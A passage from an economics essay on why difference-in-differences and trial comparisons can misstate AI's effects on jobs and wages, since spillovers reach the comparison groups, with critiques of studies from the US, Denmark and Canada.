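A study of AI and jobs could find a large shift from exposed to unexposed workers mainly because employers or customers can easily replace one with the other. AI's effect on both groups together depends on the alternatives outside the study. For copywriters, those alternatives include every other occupation. For the whole workforce, they are mostly employers using machines and people not working, which is a different kind of substitution.

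The scale effect can also be larger than the DiD estimate. Early studies of American cigarette taxes compared states that raised their taxes with states that didn't, and found that a $1-a-pack tax raised retail prices by about $1. But if manufacturers set one wholesale price for the whole country, a tax in one state can also raise prices in the others. A national tax would then raise prices by more than the state comparisons suggest. Similarly, if workers can move freely between cities, a business tax that lowers productivity might reduce wages everywhere and leave almost no difference between taxed and untaxed cities.

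### Randomised trials inside one market

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't prevent them from affecting each other. Munro, Kuang and Wager (2021), in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*, analyse a trial in which researchers randomly treat some participants in a single large market. They define the direct effect as how much a participant's treatment changes that participant's own outcome, and the indirect effect as how much it changes everyone else's outcomes in total. The sum of the two is the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment.

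When almost no sellers are treated in the farming example, treating one more has a direct effect of about +0.2 and an indirect effect of about −0.4, spread across all the other sellers. The total effect is therefore about −0.2. A standard trial measures only the +0.2 because it compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated sellers.

Munro and colleagues show that researchers can estimate the indirect effect by adding small random discounts or fees to the trial and measuring how supply, demand and outcomes respond to prices. The estimate combines how far the treatment shifts supply or demand, how much the price must move to rebalance the market, and how much that price change affects people's outcomes.

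One test of the method uses simulated data based on a cash transfer programme in the Philippines. In an earlier field experiment, Filmer and colleagues found that families receiving the transfer bought more eggs, and that egg prices rose in remote villages. Children in ineligible families ate less protein and grew less well. In the simulation, the direct effect on children's height-for-age score is +0.317 standard deviations and the indirect effect is −0.132, for a total effect of +0.185. A standard trial within one village would therefore overstate the benefit by about 70%.

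The method estimates the effect of slightly expanding treatment from its current level. Treating everyone could push prices far outside the range in the experiment, and Munro and colleagues say that nobody can estimate the effect of full treatment from one connected market without further assumptions. In the farming example, extending the initial −0.2 to the whole industry would predict a 20% fall in revenue, but the true fall is 16.7%. The method also requires all spillovers to pass through prices that researchers can observe and adjust. Online marketplaces may meet this condition, since they already hand out coupons at random, but nobody can randomly adjust wages across an economy.

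AI can affect untreated people on an online marketplace without changing prices. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies an AI tool that wrote cover letters tailored to each job. Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short projects, introduced the tool in April 2023, and only members on the more expensive plans could use it. Cui and colleagues compare members with and without access and estimate that access raised the chance of a callback from an employer by 5.2%, though they warn that this result isn't robust.

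Cui and colleagues find no evidence that interviews, hiring or wages changed across the site as a whole. This would be expected if applicants with the tool gained mainly at the expense of others. They call the finding preliminary. It comes from following the site over time, so other events could have hidden a small change.

The clearer spillover is in how employers read applications. After the launch, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Applicants who had always tailored letters by hand therefore lost part of their advantage. Employers relied more on reputation scores instead, which may favour established freelancers over newcomers. Random discounts wouldn't reveal this effect, because it works through what employers believe.

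### Comparison groups at different distances

Minton and Mulligan's own solution relies on market frictions, such as distance or transport costs, that keep some untreated units partly or wholly out of reach. Suppose the farmers live in an isolated valley and half of them have AI. In the next valley, nobody has AI and the price is still 1. Comparing treated farmers with those in the next valley gives the effect on the treated, −0.008. Comparing them with their untreated neighbours gives DiD, +0.165. If $\lambda$ is one half, rearranging the weighted average gives

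$$\varepsilon = \frac{-0.008 - 0.5 \times 0.165}{0.5} \approx -0.18.$$

The true figure is −0.167. The estimate is slightly off because the formula is exact only for small changes. The scale effect lies outside the range between the two comparisons, so averaging them would give a worse estimate than using the closer one alone.

The calculation works poorly when the treated share, $\lambda$, is small, because it divides by $\lambda$. An error of one percentage point in the effect on the treated becomes a two-point error in the scale effect when half the farmers are treated, and a 100-point error when 1% are.

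Often no untreated unit is completely isolated, but spillovers weaken with distance. Minton and Mulligan model this with many producers spaced evenly around a circle, each setting a price that depends equally on its own costs and on the average price of its two nearest rivals. If AI cuts one producer's costs by $1, its price falls by about 58 cents, its neighbours' prices fall by about 15 cents, and prices on the far side hardly change. The treated producer's price therefore falls about 58 cents more than prices on the far side and about 42 cents more than its neighbours' prices. In this model, cutting every producer's costs by $1 lowers prices by $1, which is the sum of those two differences.

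Adding the two comparisons is correct only because producers in the model give equal weight to their own costs and their rivals' prices. Different weights would require a different formula, as would measuring effects on quantities. Researchers can use the distances only if they know how spillovers spread through the market.

Using both a near and a far comparison group could work for an AI product confined to one place, such as a dispatch system that only some taxi drivers in one city use. Other drivers in that city would be the near group, and drivers in a distant city would be the far group. For general-purpose AI, a far group is hard to find. Chatbots reached most regions and occupations at about the same time, and physical distance does little to prevent spillovers when a copywriter in Ohio competes online with one in Manila.

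*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off. If researchers draw the affected zone too narrowly, the comparison group still includes units affected by spillovers, but if they draw it too widely, they discard usable comparisons and lose statistical power. When a technology is used everywhere, a zone wide enough to contain all the spillovers includes everyone, so no comparison group remains.

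Comparing heavily affected markets with lightly affected ones would still capture spillovers that stay local. But an effect that doesn't fade with distance, such as a change in national interest rates, would cancel out of the comparison no matter how far apart the markets are.

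## How AI's effects reach people and firms with little exposure

Competition in a shared product market is only one of the ways AI can change jobs and pay in the comparison group. When AI reduces jobs in exposed occupations, a study overstates the loss if AI also adds jobs to the comparison group, and understates it if AI removes jobs from that group.

The table applies this rule to the main channels.

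| Channel | Jobs in the comparison group | Measured job loss in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers take less exposed jobs | Rise | Too large |
| Firms using AI undercut rivals that don't | Fall | Too small |
| Firms buy cheaper AI-made services | Rise | Too large |
| Higher productivity raises incomes and spending | Rise | Too large |
| Displaced workers spend less | Fall | Too small |
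| Data-centre projects hire building workers | Rise | Too large |
| Data-centre projects raise interest rates and energy prices | Fall | Too small |
| The central bank cuts interest rates | Rise | Too large |
| Governments lose tax revenue and cut spending | Fall | Too small |
| The comparison group adopts AI too | Fall | Too small |
| Students avoid exposed fields | Rise | Too large |

### Workers who move into less exposed jobs

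When a copywriter takes a job in a café, café employment rises, but so does competition for café work, which tends to lower pay there. Koca (2025) points out that exposed workers can limit their wage loss by switching to their next-best occupation, but that this creates new competition for the people already in it. A study comparing the two occupations would therefore overstate the job loss in copywriting, because café employment rose, and understate the pay loss, because café wages fell. A graduate who would have become a copywriter but starts in a café instead has the same effect, though this doesn't appear in layoff figures.

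Where these workers go depends largely on their skills. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, models 306 US occupations by how much each uses cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills. In the model, people who are productive in one occupation tend to be productive in others that use the same skills, so they move easily between those occupations. To estimate how easily they move, Fan uses data on how employment responded to wage changes during an earlier wave of automation, between 1980 and 2000.

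If all occupations were equally close substitutes, a 1% rise in one occupation's relative wage would raise its relative employment by about 3.1%. When Fan accounts for the skills that occupations use, the figure is about 4.8% between cognitive occupations and 1.1% between occupations that use different skills. About two-thirds of the movement between occupations happens among those that use the same skill.

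Fan illustrates the mechanism with four equally large occupations, two cognitive and two manual. Call them market research, financial analysis, welding and assembly. Suppose AI reduces demand for market researchers by enough to cut their pay by 20% if nobody could change jobs. Fan's formulas, with the estimates above and a value of 1.34 for how easily employers substitute between occupations, give approximately these effects:

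| Occupation | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Market research | −9.9% | −13.5% |
| Financial analysis | −5.6% | +7.4% |
| Welding | −2.3% | +3.0% |
| Assembly | −2.3% | +3.0% |

In Fan's model, market researchers' pay falls by 9.9%. A study comparing them with financial analysts would find a fall of only about 4 points, because the analysts' pay also falls, while a comparison with welders would find about 8. Employment in market research falls by 13.5%, but the same comparisons would show falls of about 21 points against financial analysts and 16.5 against welders. Financial analysts are the closest comparison group, yet they give the least accurate estimate for both outcomes. Total employment doesn't change, because the model has a fixed workforce. The wage figures also leave out the missing intercept, which here is any general rise in pay from higher output. Fan omits it because it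 cancels when one occupation's wage is compared with another's.

Researchers usually look for a comparison group that resembles the exposed one, since similar occupations are more likely to have followed parallel trends. Financial analysts, for example, probably respond to interest rates and remote work much as market researchers do. But market researchers who lose their jobs also apply for jobs as financial analysts. Matching more closely on skills therefore makes parallel trends more plausible, but it also makes it more likely that AI's effects on the exposed group spill over to the comparison group, which violates the assumption of no interference.

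If AI affects market research, it will probably affect financial analysis too. Fan had ChatGPT judge whether AI could do each of about 19,200 tasks, and found exposure concentrated in cognitive occupations. By these judgments, AI could do 86% of economists' tasks and 71% of electrical engineers' tasks, but only 8% of licensed practical nurses' tasks. Most of the jobs that displaced cognitive workers could easily enter are therefore exposed as well, and few of these workers can move into low-exposure jobs that need different skills. Among comparison groups, displaced workers are most likely to affect cognitive occupations with low exposure, such as management. AI could do only 28% of chief executives' tasks, but their work needs much the same mix of skills as engineering. Nurses and cooks are less likely to be affected by this particular spillover, though they differ from programmers in almost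 every other respect.

Fan's estimates come from automation that mainly replaced manual work, and the AI results assume that a given level of exposure to AI changes wages as much as the same level of exposure to that automation did. The general pattern still seems likely to hold. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also notes that occupations closely connected to highly exposed ones may be more affected than their own exposure scores suggest.

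Exposed workers are often well placed to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores occupations on characteristics that help people through a job change. Of the 37.1 million US workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. So far there is little sign that many have left their fields. Lightcast's *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?* finds that the most common next job for software engineers, translators and search-engine specialists is still in the same occupation, about as often as before 2022. But career profiles show the next job only for people who found one, and they miss graduates who never entered the occupation. Those who do change careers seem to move into work close to their existing skills. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career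 changes* (2026) finds that people moving into AI roles come most often from research and data analysis, which involve similar work.

### Prices and incomes

When AI makes a service cheaper, rivals that don't use it have to lower their prices or lose customers. If those rivals are the comparison group, the difference between the two groups overstates the gain to firms that adopted AI, as in the farming example. It also understates any job losses at the adopting firms, because the rivals are cutting jobs too.

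When AI lowers the price of a service, customers benefit even if they make little use of AI themselves. A restaurant that pays less for bookkeeping and advertising may be able to hire another cook. Households that spend less on one thing can buy more of another, so the extra demand may appear in an industry with no connection to AI. *AI and jobs* describes how lower prices can either raise employment in the industry that adopted the technology or shift demand to other sectors. In the second case, the job loss measured in exposed occupations overstates the loss across the economy.

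Unemployment can depend more on how much firms expand when their costs fall than on how many people they dismiss. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. When AI costs 70% as much as a human worker, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points, and most of the dismissed workers find other jobs. When AI costs the same as a human, unemployment rises by 9.2 points. Firms dismiss nobody in that case, but they fill vacancies with AI and have no savings to fund expansion. These results follow from the simulation's rules and have not been confirmed in any real labour market, but they show that few layoffs can coincide with a large effect on everyone looking for work.

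Changes in income also affect both groups. If AI raises profits and some wages, the people who receive them spend more on meals, haircuts and home repairs, and employment in the less exposed jobs that provide these services rises. If many office workers lose their salaries, spending on the same services falls. Both can happen at once in different places, so restaurants near an office district may lose customers while those near a technology company's headquarters gain them. The net effect on the comparison group therefore depends on how much of the income from AI goes to people who spend it, and on where they live.

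### Data centres, central banks and government budgets

Electricians and concrete workers do mostly physical work, so they usually count as unexposed to AI. But they also build data centres, and a building boom raises their wages and employment. If a study used them as a comparison group for programmers, part of that gain would look like a loss to programmers.

The same investment can harm other unexposed workers. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete for credit with everyone else, which pushes up interest rates and reduces housebuilding. Data centres also use a lot of electricity, and if supply is slow to respond, electricity prices rise for factories and restaurants. When workers in the unexposed comparison group are harmed in these ways, the measured loss in exposed occupations is too small. The balance of gains and harms to unexposed workers may also change over time, since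 the construction jobs end once the data centres are built but the demand for electricity continues.

Central banks respond to the whole economy, so they can transmit AI's effects to people who have no other connection to AI. If AI lowers inflation or raises unemployment, the central bank may cut interest rates, which supports employment in both the exposed and unexposed groups. If AI investment overheats the economy, the central bank may raise rates.

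If a rate change affects both groups equally, it changes the effect on the exposed group but not the gap between the groups, so it becomes part of the missing intercept.

AI can also affect people and firms with little exposure through government budgets. If AI replaces taxed wages with profits that governments tax more lightly, revenue falls, and governments may eventually employ fewer teachers and care workers. But if AI raises output enough, revenue may grow and pay for more public employment. Displaced workers who receive unemployment benefits can also keep spending at local businesses.

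### AI use in the comparison group

Workers in occupations with low exposure scores can use AI too. Suppose 60% of workers in the exposed group and 40% in the comparison group use AI, and the effect on employment per user is the same in both. The employment gap between the groups then reflects only the 20-point difference in use, so it captures a third of AI's effect on the exposed group. As AI use in the comparison group catches up, the gap shrinks, and a study could report that AI's effect is fading even though more workers are using it.

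Dividing the gap in outcomes by the gap in AI use would correct for the less exposed group's use of AI only if AI affected both groups in the same way, which is doubtful. An accountant might use AI to handle twice as many clients, while a plumber might use it to write invoices.

### Acting before AI can do the work

Employers may stop hiring for jobs they expect AI to take over. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) surveyed managers and found that 31.3% expect AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expect an increase, and most of the rest expect no effect.

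The bias depends on whether employers act before the study starts. Suppose employment in the exposed group would have been 100 at the start, but a hiring freeze has already reduced it to 98. If it later falls to 91 and the comparison group doesn't change, the study will measure a loss of 7 when the true loss is 9. Most AI studies start from the release of ChatGPT, which surprised most employers, so the bias in those studies is probably small. It is more serious in studies of later products that companies announced in advance.

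A hiring freeze that begins after the study's start date shows up in the employment gap between more and less exposed industries. But the freeze reflects what employers expect of AI, and they could reverse it if AI falls short of those expectations. Employers in less exposed industries may also hire less because they expect AI to affect them later. Employment in the comparison group then falls too, and the gap understates the job losses.

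*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) finds that German employers who changed their beliefs about automation also changed their business expectations and investment plans, but not how many people they hired or dismissed. Records from Germany's largest aggregator of job advertisements show no change in their vacancies either. Managers' survey answers are therefore weak evidence of what they have already done.

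Students have more reason to act early, because a degree takes years. If some choose nursing over computer science, the supply of programmers falls and the supply of nurses rises after they graduate. The employment gap between the two occupations then widens even if employers' demand for programmers hasn't changed since those students enrolled. The same shift in supply may narrow the wage gap.

### What the cover-letter estimate measures

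Cui and colleagues, who studied the cover-letter tool on Freelancer.com, write out what their callback estimate measures when applicants affect one another. Let $Y(d, m)$ be an applicant's outcome, where $d$ is 1 with access to the tool and 0 without, and $m$ is the state of the market, $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after it. $A$ is 1 for applicants who got access. The estimate is then

$$\underbrace{E[Y(1,m_1) - Y(0,m_1) \mid A=1]}_{\text{effect of own access}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0,m_1) - Y(0,m_0) \mid A=1] - E[Y(0,m_1) - Y(0,m_0) \mid A=0]}_{\text{difference in spillovers}}$$

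The difference in outcomes between applicants with and without access to an AI tool has two parts. The first is the benefit of having access in a market that has already adjusted to the tool. The second is any difference in how much that adjustment affected the two groups. The comparison therefore misses any change that affected all applicants equally.

Cui and colleagues argue that the difference in spillovers between the two groups is probably small, because both wrote similarly tailored letters and had similar callback rates before the launch. But applicants with access had an average reputation score of 0.77, compared with 0.59 for those without, and employers relied on reputation more after the launch. The relationship between reputation and callbacks strengthened by 22%, or about 1.3 percentage points per full point of score. Multiplied by the 0.18 gap in scores, this gives applicants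 with access a relative gain of about 0.23 percentage points even if the tool did nothing for them, compared with a total estimate of 0.38 points. The calculation is rough, since reputation may have become a better predictor partly because people with good reputations had the tool. Still, the difference in spillovers could be a large part of the result.

Even if the estimated gap is accurate, callbacks for people with access may have risen by much less than 5.2%. These people submitted about 85% of all applications. If the total number of callbacks was fixed, which fits the lack of any visible change in interviews across the site, they could gain only the callbacks that others lost. The gap of 0.38 percentage points would then consist of a gain of about 0.06 points for applicants with access and a loss of about 0.32 points for those without. That gain would be less than 1% of the 7.37% callback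 rate before the launch.

The comparison group also had another way to use AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool came out, and anyone could pay $20 a month to write letters with it. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect on the difference between the groups had stopped changing within a month. Without their adjustment for GPT-4, the estimated rise in callbacks is 0.78 points, about twice as large as with it.

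The evidence on how employers read cover letters doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. The relationship between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from GPT-4, so the 36% may not apply only to letters that people wrote themselves.

### When letters stop carrying information

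In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate what would happen across the market if cover letters lost all their value as a signal of ability. They study coding jobs on the same site, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and more able workers found it easier, so employers could use it to judge ability.

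Galdin and Silbert fit a model of this process to data from before the spread of language models, then simulate the same market without letters. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%, partly because applicants can compete only on price. This hurts able workers, who tend to ask for more money. Workers as a group are 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers are slightly better off because lower wages more than make up for weaker hires.

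In this simulated market, a comparison between applicants with and without an AI writing tool would find no effect, because letters don't influence employers. Yet the most able workers have lost almost a fifth of their jobs, whether or not they used AI.

The simulation is an extreme case. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages after the tool's launch, and the link between letters and callbacks weakened by only about half. The two studies also differ on whether employers have a good substitute for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, while Cui and colleagues found that employers turned to reputation when letters became less useful. Employers may fill jobs at the same rate and wage but choose worse candidates, and totals for the whole site would not show this.

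### A test for spillovers in academic publishing

In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026) try to measure how much spillovers affect their own results. They study 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences. They classify researchers as AI-assisted writers if twelve words associated with chatbots became more common in their titles and abstracts after 2022. They then match each AI-assisted writer to a researcher with a similar record whose writing shows no such increase. By 2025, the AI-assisted writers' output had risen by 72% relative to the comparison group.

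A researcher in the comparison group may benefit from a co-author's use of AI, for example by receiving a draft that needs less editing. This would raise the group's output and make the 72% estimate too small. Filimonovic and colleagues therefore drop researchers with links to AI-assisted writers from that group, then repeat the matching and the estimate.

| Comparison authors dropped | Output gap in 2025 |
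|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Those who had worked with a future AI-assisted writer before ChatGPT | 81% |
| Those who worked with an AI-assisted writer at any time from 2019 to 2025 | 88% |

Both changes are in the direction we would expect if co-authors helped the comparison group. Taken literally, the increase from 72% to 88% means that these links had raised the group's output by about 9%, since 1.88 divided by 1.72 is about 1.09.

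The true spillover could be larger or smaller than that 9%. Researchers who never worked with an AI-assisted writer tend to have fewer collaborators, and their output might have grown more slowly even without AI. Repeating the matching also changes which AI-assisted writers remain in the sample. Filimonovic and colleagues accept that some of the increase may come from these changes, and they can't separate that part from the spillover.

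Dropping co-authors also doesn't remove spillovers that reach people in other ways. The remaining comparison authors may use AI for coding or data analysis, which leaves no trace in an abstract and makes the measured gap too small. They also compete with AI-assisted writers for space in the same journals, which makes it too large. Suppose journals publish a fixed number of papers, and each group would have published 100 without AI. A 72% gap then means about 126 papers for the AI-assisted writers and 74 for the others, with no change in the total. Journals can expand, so AI probably raises total output, but removing every co-author from the comparison group would not show by how much. Filimonovic and colleagues expect editors and reviewers to raise their standards as AI-assisted writing spreads, which could shrink or eliminate the advantage.

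## What the main studies of AI and jobs identify

The best-known studies of AI and employment could all be right despite their seemingly contradictory results, because each measures a different gap and removes a different set of economy-wide effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen relative to employment in less exposed ones. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, find almost no difference between Danish workers who use chatbots and similar workers who don't. Makridis and Johnston, who summarise their working paper in *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication, find that employment has grown faster in more exposed American industries.

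| Study | Groups compared | Main result | AI effects the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed US occupations | 19% shortfall by June 2026 | Those shared by young workers in all occupations |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% by December 2024 | Those shared by everyone in an occupation |
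| Makridis and Johnston | The same US industries in different states | Output about 10% higher and employment 3.9% higher per standard deviation of exposure | Those shared by a whole state or a whole national industry |

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

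Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had also grown by 10%, it would stand at 1.10 times its starting level. It stands at 0.89 times that level, so the shortfall is

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19.$$

Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. This is useful evidence, because a slump in demand for software or office services should have hurt experienced staff too. But it isn't conclusive, since a senior programmer with AI may take over work that a firm once gave to juniors. AI would then be helping older workers and hurting younger ones.

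Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than causal, partly because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. These occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and lost that lead by November 2022. They then fell about another 17 points behind, which is more than a return to normal would explain. But given this uneven history, they may not have followed the same trend as the least exposed occupations after 2022 even without AI.

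Education is a bigger problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. If the graduate share reflects a separate trouble in the graduate job market, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

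The gap is also much smaller in a large Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly for education, health and public administration, where changes in the survey's weighting may explain part of the difference.

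Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is good evidence against mass displacement, but measuring AI's effect would also require knowing how employment would have changed without AI. The sample also includes only firms that survived the whole period, and these grew faster than employers nationally.

Earlier versions of the paper led with a different estimate, a relative decline of 13% in data to July 2025. That estimate compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, which protects against shocks to particular firms. But this comparison also removes any effect of AI on a firm's overall hiring.

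### Counting one worker twice

The 19% shortfall is based on the assumption that the less exposed group would have grown just as much without AI. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and AI causes one person to work in a less exposed occupation instead of an exposed one. The exposed group now has 99 workers and the less exposed group has 101. The comparison shows a shortfall of two workers, although only one person moved and nobody lost work. That person is counted twice, as a loss to the exposed group and as a gain to the less exposed group.

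The double counting could be worse in the ADP data, because about 57% of young workers were in exposed occupations in November 2022. The table starts from 100 young workers, 57 of them in exposed occupations, under the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

| Growth without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on less exposed jobs | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
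| +10% | −12 | 0 | −12 |
| −2% | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| +15% | −15 | −2 | −17 |

All three rows produce a 19% shortfall. In the second row, five people changed their line of work and total youth employment was unaffected, but the shortfall would usually be interpreted as twelve missing jobs.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by 1.9%, so the second row is correct only if their employment would have fallen by about as much without AI. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by up to 11%, which suggests that youth employment would also have grown without AI. That makes the second row less likely, but the size and schooling of age groups also change from year to year, and AI may have caused some of the growth among older workers.

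Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether young workers had begun switching between more and less exposed occupations at a different rate, and found little change. This limits double counting among people who already had jobs. But they also found that the gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more departures. The check can't detect graduates who start in a less exposed occupation because they couldn't find an exposed job, and this route is probably more important when employers cut jobs by hiring less.

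### Danish adopters and non-adopters

Humlum and Vestergaard measured which workers actually use AI, whereas exposure scores only show who could. They worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in eleven highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The late-2024 round drew about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and occupation.

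Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged use and 4% if it didn't, but users had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers compared changes in earnings since November 2022, the difference was close to zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day.

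The study compares only people in the same occupation in the same month, so it can't detect a fall in pay that affects all Danish accountants equally. The worker survey also covers only people who were employed in one of the eleven occupations in mid-2024, so it excludes anyone who had left those occupations by then or never entered them.

The workplace-level estimates fill some of these gaps. For example, chatbot users in an office might take over their colleagues' work, leading the employer to let two colleagues go. Comparing users' earnings with those of non-users elsewhere would miss the dismissals, but comparing total hours across workplaces would find them. Humlum and Vestergaard found that total hours changed no differently at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at other workplaces, again to within 2%. They also followed everyone who had worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT,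 including people who later left, and found no difference in hours.

Early-career employment has fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it has in the US. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbot use, and Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of employment at those workplaces. Multiplying the two gives a fall of at most 0.14 points, compared with an overall decline of about 0.6 points. They conclude that adoption explains at most a small part of the decline. The calculation resembles the one Autor and colleagues used to scale up the China shock, and it has the same weakness, since it assumes that AI had no effect on workplaces that don't encourage its use.

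That assumption could fail if employers that haven't adopted chatbots also freeze hiring in anticipation of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes and the state of the economy as possible causes of the Danish decline.

"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" discusses the missing intercept, the effect shared by exposed and unexposed groups, by name and gives several reasons to think it is small. The eleven exposed occupations it studies kept a stable share of Danish hours and earnings, about 20%, before and after chatbots arrived. A spillover confined to those occupations would have changed that share, but a proportional change across the whole economy would not. In the survey, 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. People know their own pay, but they can't know whether it would have risen faster without chatbots.

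Their most interesting argument comes from a model of the labour market, in which adopters can affect non-adopters only if the adopters' own employment or pay changes. This usually makes sense, because an accountancy firm that wins clients from its rivals will need more staff than they do, and researchers comparing them would find the difference. But suppose AI lets adopting firms do 10% more work per hour, and they cut prices until they sell 10% more than their rivals. Hours at the two kinds of firm then stay equal, even if hours in the industry as a whole change. Customers are unlikely to respond in exactly this way in all eleven occupations, so the argument is reasonable for spillovers from adoption, but it doesn't address anticipation.

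Some spillovers within workplaces have already appeared, though not in pay. About 4% of workers who don't use chatbots reported extra work because of them. The figure was 10% among teachers, largely from dealing with students' use of AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Chandar and Klein Teeselink's *AI and Labor Around the World* (2026) for four other difficulties in comparing adopters with non-adopters: firms choose whether to adopt, data on adoption are poor, employers act in anticipation, and general equilibrium effects reach non-adopters too. How researchers measure adoption may also matter a great deal. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) contrasts the Danish result with work by Hosseini and Lichtinger, who identified American adopters from their job advertisements and found that those firms had cut junior employment. Some of the difference between those adopters and other firms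 predated adoption. The Danish data end in December 2024, so they cover only the first two years of chatbots and none of the more capable systems that followed.

### Industries with more and less exposure

Makridis and Johnston study whole industries within states, using government records that cover over 95% of US employers from 2017 to 2024. They score each industry in each state by the occupations it employed before the pandemic. The oil industry in Texas, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers than the oil industry in Oklahoma, so AI could affect the two differently.

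By 2024, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to AI had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger wage bill. The data cover entire industries, so they include new firms and workers who change employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample excludes new firms, so it can show job losses at existing companies even while the industry as a whole grows.

Makridis and Johnston write that "AI is not destroying jobs," but their comparison can't establish that. They control for everything that changed across a state or across an industry nationwide in a given year. This removes the effects of recessions and oil prices, but also any effect AI had across a whole state or industry. Employment in exposed industries could therefore have risen relative to other industries while AI reduced employment overall.

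The effect on total employment also depends on where the additional workers came from. The employment gains are concentrated in states where people changed jobs often before AI, and are close to zero elsewhere. Makridis and Johnston interpret this as workers moving into newly productive roles. That is plausible, but if those workers left less exposed industries, the study counts them twice, as a gain in the exposed group and a loss in the comparison group. Two industries of equal size, one standard deviation apart in AI exposure, could show the 3.9% gap because one gained about 2% and the other lost about 2%. If the workers had previously been unemployed, total employment would have risen too. Makridis and Johnston acknowledge that they don't study movement between sectors.

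The timing also raises doubt about whether AI caused the gap. The effects begin in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier products such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code. But much of the economy also reopened in 2021, and industries with many office workers may have recovered differently across states.

The same caution applies to the estimate that workers receive only 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. It divides the wage gap between exposed and other industries by the output gap between them. If AI also changed wages or profits in all industries, workers' share of the extra output nationally could be quite different.

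### When hiring falls in both groups

A Statistics Canada study concluded that young Canadians are finding it harder to get hired, but that AI is not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (November 2026). Hiring of young people had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in highly exposed ones.

The most natural explanation for a fall in youth hiring across both exposed and unexposed jobs is something other than AI. But AI could also cause this pattern if workers displaced from exposed jobs took other jobs that would have gone to young people. Suppose, for illustration, that youth hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 15% in the others. Comparing the two groups would attribute 5 percentage points of the fall in exposed jobs to AI. That is correct if a weak economy caused a 15% fall in both groups. If AI caused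 the entire fall in both, the comparison misses 15 of the 20 points in exposed jobs and all 15 in the others.

Other Canadian evidence favours the weak economy as the main cause. *The Weakest Link*, a report from the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, finds that the slowing economy clearly helps explain the poor youth job market. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) finds that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Spillovers could explain most of the fall in low-exposure hiring only if AI had pushed a great many people out of exposed jobs, which is hard to reconcile with growth in both groups. A smaller spillover could easily exist. Mehdi and Frenette say they can't separate AI's effects from those of the adjustment after the pandemic, rapid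 demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

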